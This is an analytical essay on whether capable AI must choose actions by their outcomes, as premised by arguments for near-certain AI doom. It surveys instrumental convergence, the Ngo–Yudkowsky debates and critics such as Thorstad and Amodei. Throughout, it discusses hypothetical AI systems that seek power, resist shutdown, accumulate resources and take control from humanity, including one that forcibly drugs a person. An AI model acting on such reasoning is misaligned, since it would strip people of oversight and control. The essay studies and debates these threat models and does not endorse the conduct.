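# Whether general competence must be consequentialist, as the premise behind high-confidence AI doom arguments

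## What do "consequentialist" and "instrumental convergence" mean in arguments for AI doom?

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence expect that building AI far more capable than people, with anything like present methods, would almost certainly end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics reply that the arguments don't justify this much confidence. They usually target instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and power help with nearly any goal, so nearly any AI with goals will pursue them. Some defenders answer that their confidence rests instead on the claim that any mind good enough at solving hard and varied problems must choose its actions by their outcomes, and so will act like an agent with goals. People in the field use "consequentialist" and "instrumental convergence" loosely, which obscures much of what they disagree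 about.

### Choosing actions by their outcomes

A cat hunting a mouse moves differently depending on where it starts and which doors are shut, but very often it still catches the mouse. Knowing that the cat hunts mice is therefore more useful for predicting it than knowing any particular sequence of steps. Two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed this example in a recorded conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known proponent of near-certain doom, called the whole cat a "baby consequentialist".

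Consequentialist cognition means predicting the outcomes of possible actions and choosing an action for its predicted outcome. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the prediction that an AI which values only paperclips will try to make itself smarter. This prediction assumes that the AI can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, that it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and that it takes the action with the better forecast. If any of these assumptions is false, there is no longer a reason to expect the AI to try to improve itself.

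A cat probably doesn't do all this. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution and learning have tuned the cat's brain bit by bit, so that it looks up movements that lead it to the mouse without picturing any future. Arbital's word for such cases is "pseudoconsequentialist". Natural selection is the largest-scale example. It produced spiders that weave webs as if they foresaw the prey, but it doesn't forecast, so it did not promptly adjust when people started using birth control. A chess program that searches ahead through possible moves does forecast, but only about chess. Humans forecast across domains. A person can plan to win a game in order to win a tournament, rent a car with the prize money, and drive it to the supermarket for milk. People worried about AI have this forecasting across domains in mind.

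In arguments for AI doom, "consequentialist" describes a mind that chooses actions by their expected results, whatever its morals. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. A burglar who chooses the window least likely to set off the alarm is reasoning as a consequentialist in the first sense. So is a judge who picks a train by its arrival time, even if she believes that promises bind regardless of results.

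The *consequentialism premise* holds that any sufficiently capable and general cognition must be consequentialist, which is a much stronger claim than that consequentialist reasoning exists or is useful. Ngo doubted the premise in the 2021 conversation, suggesting that a mind could as plausibly have a rough goal like obedience as one like maximising paperclips. Yudkowsky thought obedience was a much less natural goal, citing the complexity of the world and the number of rules needed to get by in it.

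### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Most versions of the doom argument also draw on two theses that the philosopher Bostrom (2012) stated in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not automatically be wise or kind. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals the machines that people actually build will have.

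The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. An agent can pursue these without having a drive for any of them. Bostrom points out that few people have a drive to fill out tax returns, yet filing them is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it prevents trouble that would interfere with many other goals.

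Bostrom hedged the thesis more than people often assume. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for extra intelligence of its own. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources or that competes with others of similar power. An agent may even rewrite its own goals so that others can trust it in a bargain. The far-reaching conclusions, such as unlimited acquisition of resources, apply mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Such a machine might keep acquiring resources even if it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, so that it could check and recheck the count, provided this did not sacrifice anything it cared about.

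The thesis also combines a claim about goals with a prediction about agents, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some things, including power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". That inference requires an agent that notices power would help and acts on it, so the agent must be at least roughly consequentialist. Thorstad notes that many arguments in this area assume artificial agents that have goals and optimise them, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

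Bostrom's paper builds the assumption into its definition of "intelligence", which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent that is intelligent in this sense is a consequentialist by definition, and the instrumental convergence thesis is well supported for such agents. The consequentialism premise is the further claim that an AI able to run a company or do original physics must be intelligent in this sense.

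### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for doom runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything.
2. The AI pursues outcomes: it picks what to do by what will come of it. (The consequentialism premise enters here.)
3. The outcomes it pursues are not the ones people would have chosen.
4. Power serves those outcomes, so the AI has reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off. (Instrumental convergence enters here.)
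5. The AI is able to take power from people who would rather keep it.
6. It does so, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Step 4 does not apply to an AI for which step 2 is false. Even if power were useful for every goal, a system that did not select its actions for their results would have no reason to seek it. According to Arbital, reasoning about convergent strategies generally relies on the agent being at least a pseudoconsequentialist.

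Published versions of the argument differ in how explicitly they state step 2. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, puts it first, as the premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts it second, after the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level and before the claim that AI will acquire the wrong goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, has no separate step for it. Carlsmith includes it in the word "agentic" when he argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems and that there will be strong incentives to do so.

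As Carlsmith words it, the argument requires only that people will be able to build agents and will want to, which is a much weaker claim than the consequentialism premise. On that view, a company might in principle have had an equally capable AI that was not an agent, and preferred the agent because it was worth more money. MIRI also mentions the commercial motive, but its "deeper reason" is that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. If MIRI is right, nobody can build an equally competent AI that is not an agent, whereas if the motive is only commercial, a law or a change of business plan could lead companies to build one.

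Thorstad observes that writers also use instrumental convergence outside step 4, to support the claim that aligned AI is hard to build, since it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A person who gives up instrumental convergence therefore also loses some of the support for step 3.

### Three grades of consequentialism

"Pursues outcomes" can mean things of very different strength, and much depends on which of them an author has in mind.

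The weakest is *plan selection*, in which a system outputs plans chosen for their predicted results, regardless of who carries them out. Ngo gave Yudkowsky the example of a planner that only writes plans for people to look at. Given a situation and a goal, it returns a way to get from one to the other, and it does this equally well for hypothetical situations. Ngo distinguished this from an agent that directly tries to achieve goals in its actual situation. The planner need not try to get its plans adopted, or do anything when nobody is asking for one.

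*Behaviourist wanting* adds persistence. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, writes that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He gives the example of a blender. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. The definition concerns only conduct, so people could apply it without any theory of how the blender worked inside, and the cat meets it whether or not it pictures the mouse in advance. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. The definition doesn't specify which outcome the system will want. Soares argues separately, with what he admits is even less support,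 that the target need not be the one the developers trained for.

A system shows *unrestrained consequentialism* when it pursues outcomes and none of its other motives or limits reliably overrides that pursuit. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI designs, calls this trait "ruthless" in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects it by default in artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. In his example, a system's objective is for a human to be happy. A ruthless optimiser would maximise the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the human then looks like a good strategy. The same trait is harmless in a narrow enough domain. MIRI notes that nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish, the leading chess program, go easy out of fairness or mercy, and Byrnes is content for ruthless AIs to play chess and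 design chips.

Most people pursue their goals within limits. A woman may work towards a promotion for ten years and never consider poisoning the other candidate. Byrnes made the corresponding point about machines when reviewing Soares's essay, arguing that an AI could want both to accomplish some distant goal and to act with integrity, and that the wish for integrity, if strong enough, would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* draws the underlying distinction between preferences over future states of the world and all other preferences. Wanting the promotion is a preference about how things turn out, whereas being unwilling to lie can be a preference about what one does now, even when a lie would turn out well. Researchers disagree about how much of the second kind could survive in a very capable AI, and so about which grade of consequentialism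 the doom argument can be based on.

### Near-certain doom and serious risk

People who take all six steps seriously still give very different probabilities of doom. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Byrnes, in what he admits is caricature, describes a larger camp with estimates from 5% to 50% and a more pessimistic camp, his own, that considers even a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, sets out much the same argument but concludes only that the probability of catastrophe is not negligible. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, has suggested 10% within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion gave a figure of more than 50%.

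High-confidence doom is a claim about what happens if such AI gets built, so step 1 can be taken as given. If each of the other five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 33% chance of being true, which would justify drastic policy. Reaching 90% would require each step to be about 98% likely. A single step at 80% caps the argument at 80%, however certain the others are. This calculation is crude because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster, but it shows why moderate doubt about step 2 or step 4 matters little to someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% and a lot to someone who puts it at 90%.

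Thorstad also objects to the modest position. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. Critics who charge overclaiming make a narrower objection. They dispute only the near-certainty of doom, and can grant that the danger is real and even that it deserves urgent attention.

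## Why move the premise from instrumental convergence to consequentialism?

Critics of the arguments for near-certain AI doom mostly attack the step in which the AI seeks power. They grant that power is useful but deny that this makes a takeover nearly certain.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad argues that the power-seeking step requires a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support. Neither Goal Realization (power would help achieve many goals) nor Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue power) establishes how much power an agent would seek. The doom argument requires what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

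Money illustrates the difference. Thorstad has many goals that money would help with, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples now and then, but he wouldn't drop them for a large gain. He does pursue money, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people would find it unappealing even if they could have it.

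Goal Realization does not imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, partly because an agent usually has several goals and must weigh them against each other. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this point about an AI that might resist being switched off. Survival may help the AI achieve one of its goals without serving its goals overall, because the AI may also care about what people prefer. An existential catastrophe would also hinder many goals that an AI could have. Predicting whether the AI would resist requires knowing what else it wants and how strongly.

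The degree of misalignment also matters. In Thorstad's example, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this alone is no reason to expect it to disempower anyone. The misalignment would have to be far worse. The AI might care much too little about human disempowerment, or it might value something else so highly that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh the harm. Thorstad thinks the usual evidence falls well short of showing misalignment this severe. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. It had acquired a wrong goal, but it was a very simple system playing a game. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer to a hypothetical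 question is weak evidence of what a much more capable model would do with a real opportunity.

A defender can reply that Thorstad's scruples come from his biology and upbringing, and that an AI might have no scruples, or only ones it would override. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the AI would be like, and the usefulness of power doesn't support it.

### How much convergence predicts

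Two philosophers have tried to work out how much one can predict about an agent from instrumental convergence alone. Both imagine a perfectly rational agent and pick its final goals at random, to represent complete ignorance about what it wants.

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* starts from a distinction much like Thorstad's, between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. The claim that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something is ambiguous between the two. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easy claim and then relies on a harder one.

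Gallow then calculates which choices an agent with random desires would favour. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires intact and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose if it stopped to hoard resources. Gallow concludes that the biases he found "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

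In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. On several versions of this definition, a random agent is more likely to choose more power than less, but many options can't be ranked by how much power they give.

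To put numbers on Tarsney's example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two abilities. It can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should rule it out. An agent that wants only one outcome should make that outcome more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance, compared with about 11% if the agent rules out another outcome. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore can't say which ability it would choose.

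This problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most of his rational agents would be tempted by such power unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very serious downsides. If even the most powerful agents face serious rivals, convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do. The point about near-absolute power gives some support to the pessimists, who mostly have in mind a superintelligence without serious rivals. But it also makes the power-seeking step of the argument depend on the later step, in which the AI is able to take over. Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, but he remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and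 most critics who accuse the pessimists of overclaiming could agree.

Tarsney and Gallow both assume that the AI is an agent with goals. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, which means they score each possible outcome of an action, weight the scores by probability, and choose the action with the highest total. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he thinks it is not at all obvious that every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. Gallow considers whether a machine could write emails, manage money and direct air traffic without wanting anything. He calls this a fair concern and sets it aside.

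### Where the confidence is supposed to come from

Defenders of near-certain doom can accept much of this and reply that instrumental convergence is only a claim about what AIs would do if they chose their actions by outcomes, which could be true even if nobody ever built such an AI. Their confidence comes from the consequentialism premise, that any AI capable enough to matter will choose its actions this way. Thorstad has other motives that keep him from robbing banks. A mind that was competent because it searched for whatever gets results would find robbery among its options, and on this view nothing else in it would reliably rule that out.

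The reply answers the complaint that convergence assumes an agent without arguing for one, but it is less effective against the other criticisms. Tarsney and Gallow granted the pessimists a rational, goal-directed agent and still found that convergence predicts only some of its choices, so arguing that capable AI must be such an agent would not answer them.

The meaning of "consequentialist" in the premise also matters. Thorstad is a consequentialist in the cognitive sense whenever he plans a journey, and he pursues his salary month after month, but he doesn't rob banks. To close the gap he points out, the premise would have to be that capable minds pursue outcomes and that no scruple reliably stops them.

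### Was the premise there all along?

Yudkowsky was already arguing from consequentialism in September 2021, years before Tarsney's and Thorstad's papers came out in 2025 and 2026. This counts against reading the move as a retreat made after critics had weakened convergence. Early in Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if someone showed him that certain problems were not, as he had long thought, searches for whatever input leads to a high-scoring result.

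Two months later Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised new work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, emailed Yudkowsky a draft summary of the conversation to check. MIRI published the emails in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah introduces consequentialism in the second step of his draft: the simplest way for an AI to produce world-changing plans is to forecast, consider obstacles and search for ways around them. In the third step he adds instrumental convergence as a further reason to expect disaster once such a planner exists. Yudkowsky corrected several phrases but did not change this order.

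Yudkowsky did object to the words "main argument", and asked people not to use them for any of his arguments unless he had done so himself. He had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other points to someone else. In a preface to the first conversation, written the same day, he explained that people used to get stuck on the orthogonality thesis, on instrumental convergence, and on whether superintelligence was possible at all. Most people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, now got stuck elsewhere, he said. So on his account, he moved from arguing for instrumental convergence to arguing for consequentialism because that was what Ngo doubted.

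Even sympathetic readers found the request hard to comply with. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* describes how its author was tempted to write "the main reason" that alignment is hard, and then remembered the request.

Shah agreed to change the wording, but he also wanted to know how much Yudkowsky's overall view depended on the argument. It might be one of several fairly independent arguments for doom, in which case losing it would change his view very little. It might be the main argument, with some emphases for Ngo's benefit, in which case refuting it would change his view a lot. Or it might just be what he and Ngo had happened to discuss. If Yudkowsky couldn't say, Shah would call it his argument in that particular dialogue. The summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) uses almost exactly those words.

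Shah's question bears directly on the charge of overclaiming. If there are several independent arguments for doom, refuting one should leave confidence high, and it isn't evasive to offer different arguments to different people. But a critic who refutes one argument and is then referred to another never finds out what would lower the estimated probability of doom. It would help if pessimists said roughly how likely they think doom would be if the consequentialism premise were false.

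Yudkowsky came closest to this in his second conversation with Ngo. Ngo asked how likely it was that humanity would be saved by what Yudkowsky called a miracle, a welcome surprise that his model of AI doesn't predict. Yudkowsky preferred not to give a number but said it was less than 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle, not because one was so improbable. Some of his confidence in doom therefore came from a low opinion of how people would respond to good luck, and that opinion could be right or wrong regardless of how capable minds work.

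In the same conversation, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism imply extinction only with the added premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. His precedent was Yudkowsky's earlier argument, against the economist Robin Hanson, that an AI could become vastly more capable by improving itself. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without any such process. Yudkowsky replied that his claims about self-improvement were still true, that other things had happened first, and that people took self-improvement for his central idea because that was where Hanson had got stuck. He agreed that one should state premises like Ngo's explicitly, but he thought his warnings about miracles already covered this one. He also asked why anyone should expect the surprise to come at consequentialism in particular.

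Ngo didn't need to expect a failure at that particular point. If an unforeseen development has already overtaken one powerful argument about AI, that is a reason to be less confident in the next one, even without knowing where it will fail.

Shah accepted much of the premise but was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AI that makes such plans. But he thought that partial precautions might hold for long enough, that an AI's planning might serve a good enough goal without much effort from its developers, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects.

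Yudkowsky was stating the premise openly in 2021, so it wasn't invented to answer recent critics. It may still be false, but critics who address only convergence have left it out. They have some excuse, because well-known versions of the argument build the premise into a definition of "intelligence" or into the word "agentic" and don't argue for it separately.

### The dispute over *The Adolescence of Technology*

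The same premise was disputed in January 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an essay about the risks of AI. The dispute began over a passage that criticised other people's warnings. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

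In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei summarizes the pessimists' argument that an AI trained on a great variety of tasks will come to seek power in general, because power helps with many of those tasks, and will then seek it in the real world at humanity's expense. He objects that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He says the argument rests on several hidden assumptions, and that one of the most important is that AI models must be focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner".

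Amodei thinks experience with real models counts against this assumption. He says models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they are first trained on. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a wholly new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goal alone.

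Amodei still expects models to develop all sorts of strange behaviour, some of it coherent and persistent and some of it destructive, and he considers this dangerous enough without claiming that disaster is certain. A model might even seek power because of its personality, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything evil masterminds are trying to accomplish. But he rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". This charge of overclaiming applies to the consequentialism premise as well as to convergence.

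In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the replies to Amodei and adds his own objections. Harlan Stewart complained that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof, since a company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world before it goes ahead. The complaint has some force as a point about policy, because Amodei wants stronger evidence than exists today before governments take much more drastic action. But it can't justify near-certainty of extinction. People can reasonably demand caution because they don't know whether a technology is safe, whereas someone who puts extinction above 90% is claiming to know a good deal.

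MIRI replied to Amodei by quoting Yudkowsky, whose text Mowshowitz reproduces. Yudkowsky denies that the argument ever assumed a single goal. He says that writers used an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wants a hundred things would give the same results. If he is right, the argument doesn't need the first half of what Amodei called an assumption, that the AI has a single goal. But the example doesn't rebut the second half, that the AI pursues its goals in a consequentialist manner. Yudkowsky's AI evaluates each action by how many paperclips it expects the action to produce, which makes it a consequentialist whether it has one goal or a hundred.

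A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that Amodei had described the pessimists' view fairly but was wrong to call ruthless consequentialism in powerful AI a hidden assumption. The commenter argued that it is a conclusion people have carefully defended. The commenter agreed with Amodei that present language models are not consequentialists, but expected developers to build consequentialist AI, either by adapting language models or by a different method, because consequentialism is effective. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky's position, given what he said to Ngo in 2021.

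Mowshowitz takes a different view: "Consequentialism is also not required for this." He argues that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it should become more powerful.

The commenter and Mowshowitz cannot both be describing the same argument. In the commenter's version, competence leads to consequentialism, which leads to the pursuit of power, so without consequentialism there is no reason to expect the AI to pursue power. If Mowshowitz is right that the argument works without consequentialism, there must be another reason to expect power-seeking. His reason is that power is useful to almost any agent, so almost any agent will seek it. Thorstad and Gallow criticise this step, which is the inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. A pessimist who tells Thorstad that the confidence comes from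 consequentialism, and then tells Amodei that consequentialism isn't needed, has gone back to the premise that Thorstad was attacking.

Some of this conflict may be about what "consequentialism" means. Mowshowitz contrasts it with virtue ethics and rule-based ethics, which suggests that he means the moral theory. An AI could have a rule-based morality and still choose most of its actions by predicting their results. If so, he doesn't contradict the commenter, but he doesn't answer Amodei either, because Amodei was writing about how models pursue their goals, not which moral theory they hold. Mowshowitz also seems to rely on something close to the consequentialism premise in his next paragraph. He writes that a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over" its psychological complexity and "effectively act optimally", and that people do the same when they become advanced enough in a particular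 field.

A pessimist could also hold both arguments separately, since two arguments for power-seeking can justify more confidence than either alone. If each had a 60% chance of being sound and the two were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one was sound. But this would raise only the probability that the AI seeks power. Both arguments still depend on the AI having the wrong goals and being able to defeat the people who resist it.

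## What reasons are given that general competence must be consequentialist?

The case for the consequentialism premise is spread over chat logs, forum posts and one popular book. It includes several arguments that people often treat as one. Some support only plan selection (outputting plans for the sake of their results), while others come closer to supporting a much stronger claim, behaviourist wanting (steering towards the same outcome whatever gets in the way).

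When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the premise in September 2021, Yudkowsky's claim was about what developers will get by default, with methods like today's and in the time they have. He said that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Soares, who moderated, thought that "you can't" was a reasonable gloss on this. But a competent mind that isn't consequentialist would refute the claim about defaults only if developers were likely to build it, and not merely because it could exist in principle.

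### A plan is a path to an outcome

The visual cortex recognises objects without choosing them for their consequences, and Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about its plans in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water". In his view, the work itself is consequentialist, whatever does it. Even a time machine with no thoughts would be doing consequentialist work if it produced instructions that in fact led to more paperclips, because a plan is a path through time to an outcome.

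The argument has two premises:

1. Solving a hard problem in the world means finding a plan that leads to a particular outcome.
2. Nearly all possible plans fail, so a system that reliably produces working plans must somehow select them by where they lead.

It follows that any system which reliably solves hard problems in the world selects plans by their outcomes.

In his notes on the conversation, Soares expanded on premise 2 by imagining a start-up plan that succeeds virtually every time anyone carries it out. Competitors will appear, and nobody can know beforehand who they will be or what they will do. He argued that the plan must therefore include ways to spot competitors, find their weak points and get back on course, whether it came from an agent, a time machine or anything else.

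The argument also covers planners that learn from human feedback. If people train a system by approving the plans they like, it selects for plans that lead to a person pressing "approve", which is also an outcome.

The conclusion is hard to deny because it covers only plan selection. Ngo defined a consequentialist as something that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve goals. This argument establishes only the skills. A navigation app, for example, picks a route by its arrival time but does nothing to make anyone follow it. Yudkowsky would answer that a powerful enough plan is dangerous whoever wrote it, but that wouldn't make the planner an agent.

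### Rules run out in a complicated world

Earlier in the debate, Ngo had suggested that something like deontology, acting on rules rather than for results, is a fairly natural way for a mind to operate. Yudkowsky's immediate thought was that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be much more efficient than they are.

Yudkowsky's argument treats the world as a complicated function that turns actions into probabilities of results. Even a simple result may require a complicated action that differs in every situation. A mind that knows the goal can search for the right action each time, while a mind that has only rules needs one for every situation that matters. If an official's decisions depend on thirty yes-or-no facts, those facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion, and nobody could write a separate rule for each. But an official who understands what the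 office is for can usually work out what to do. Yudkowsky thought that people write regulations anyway because they don't trust officials to reason honestly about the goal, so they do that reasoning in advance and give officials only the constraints.

Ngo agreed that the world is complicated and that this makes consequentialism valuable, and he withdrew the general form of his claim. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work and was following the discussion, added that people rightly prefer others to follow rules because this makes them easier to trust, and will accept a "competence tax" in exchange.

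The argument is less decisive against a machine that learns its rules, because many of the billion combinations call for the same action and a neural network can learn patterns that cover cases nobody listed. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns. Soares admitted that he had been surprised by how far such patterns went, but he still expected a "phase shift" once AI systems could make plans coherent enough to be dangerous. In his emails with Yudkowsky, Shah instead expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced the kind of plan that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. If Shah is right, there is no point at which patterns stop working and search has to replace them.

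The complexity of the world also doesn't count against rules that limit a search instead of replacing it. "Never take a bribe" is a short rule, and an official can keep it while pursuing the purpose of the office in any number of situations. Ngo granted that one can't simply replace consequentialism with deontology, but he still didn't see why a high-level goal of getting some result was more natural than a high-level goal like obedience. Obeying an order in a complicated world also takes complicated behaviour, so an obedient mind would have as much use for search as one that wanted paperclips. If the complexity argument succeeds, it shows that a competent mind will do much of its own planning, but not what it will search for or that no rule will restrict the search.

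### Abilities that come together

In his argument from shared structure, Yudkowsky told Ngo that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well and isn't also close to being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. He believed that designing machines, doing science and taking over the world also have much in common, because they all draw on the same deep patterns of problem-solving. He also believed that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments that reduce error, tends to find such patterns. If both beliefs are true, training an AI to be superhuman at one sufficiently hard task will bring it close to being able to do the others.

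Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another. It never rewarded them for building nuclear power plants, yet the same genes enabled humans to build them. Humans have a visual cortex, but they design cars without a dedicated "Car Design Cortex". He had made this point years earlier to Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 was later more general and simpler in design than even Yudkowsky had argued it would be.

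Science illustrates what the shared patterns might be. Forming hypotheses about the real world means working out what caused the data. Designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results would tell two hypotheses apart, which is already planning. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analysed data it had not helped collect would be less dangerous than one that ran experiments. Ngo thought that causal reasoning came in degrees, and that good science took much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the faculties required to do any of it, just as asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as asking them for a hundred.

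Ngo's main objection was that evolution and AI training reward different things. Humans evolved while struggling to survive. They also pass on very little knowledge through their genes, so each person has to learn almost everything afresh, and this favours pursuing goals flexibly. Developers could instead train an AI on questions and short experiments. It might become very good at extracting patterns from a few days of data but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He recalled that TransformerXL, a language model, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold jump, and thought larger ones would probably come eventually.

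Yudkowsky also argued that people who don't know what goes into proving a theorem will underestimate how much it has in common with other abilities. Ngo pointed out the opposite bias, that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would be too quick to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. Since ignorance can mislead people either way, it gives no general reason to expect abilities to occur together. The argument depends on what particular kinds of training produce.

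Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that capable AIs *can* pursue outcomes in many domains. Yudkowsky noted that the shared pattern does not mean the AI has ever driven a blue car, and he allowed that one might try to build a system that could drive blue cars but refused to. The argument therefore supports plan selection with a very wide range, but we need a further reason to think that the AI *will* use its abilities persistently.

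### Long tasks and wanting

Soares addressed this in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. People were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and were asking when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that these two facts were more or less the same.

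1. A long task involves bringing a complicated world into a particular state despite surprises.
2. A system that drifts towards a new target whenever something goes wrong will rarely finish a long task.
3. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks keeps returning to its target after each obstacle.
4. To keep returning to a target despite obstacles is to want it in the behaviourist sense.

Soares concludes that a system which is good at long tasks wants things in the behaviourist sense. He calls the connection almost tautological, and given his definition it nearly is. Byrnes, in his review of the essay, explains why the point is still worth making. A safety researcher may be relieved that language models don't work hard towards distant goals on their own, while an investor complains that no AI can yet found and run a company. Both have noticed the same limitation, which the investor is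 paying people to remove.

Soares separately claims that an AI's target need not be the one its developers trained for. Aliens who watched early hominids might have concluded that they wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, because nearly everything they wanted, such as good meals and admiring friends, served that end at the time. Humans' later use of contraception showed that they had never wanted fitness itself. Soares expects an AI to similarly end up wanting a messy mix of things that correlated with success in training. This claim could be false even if the argument about long tasks is sound. An AI might pursue exactly what its developers intended, in which case its persistence would be beneficial.

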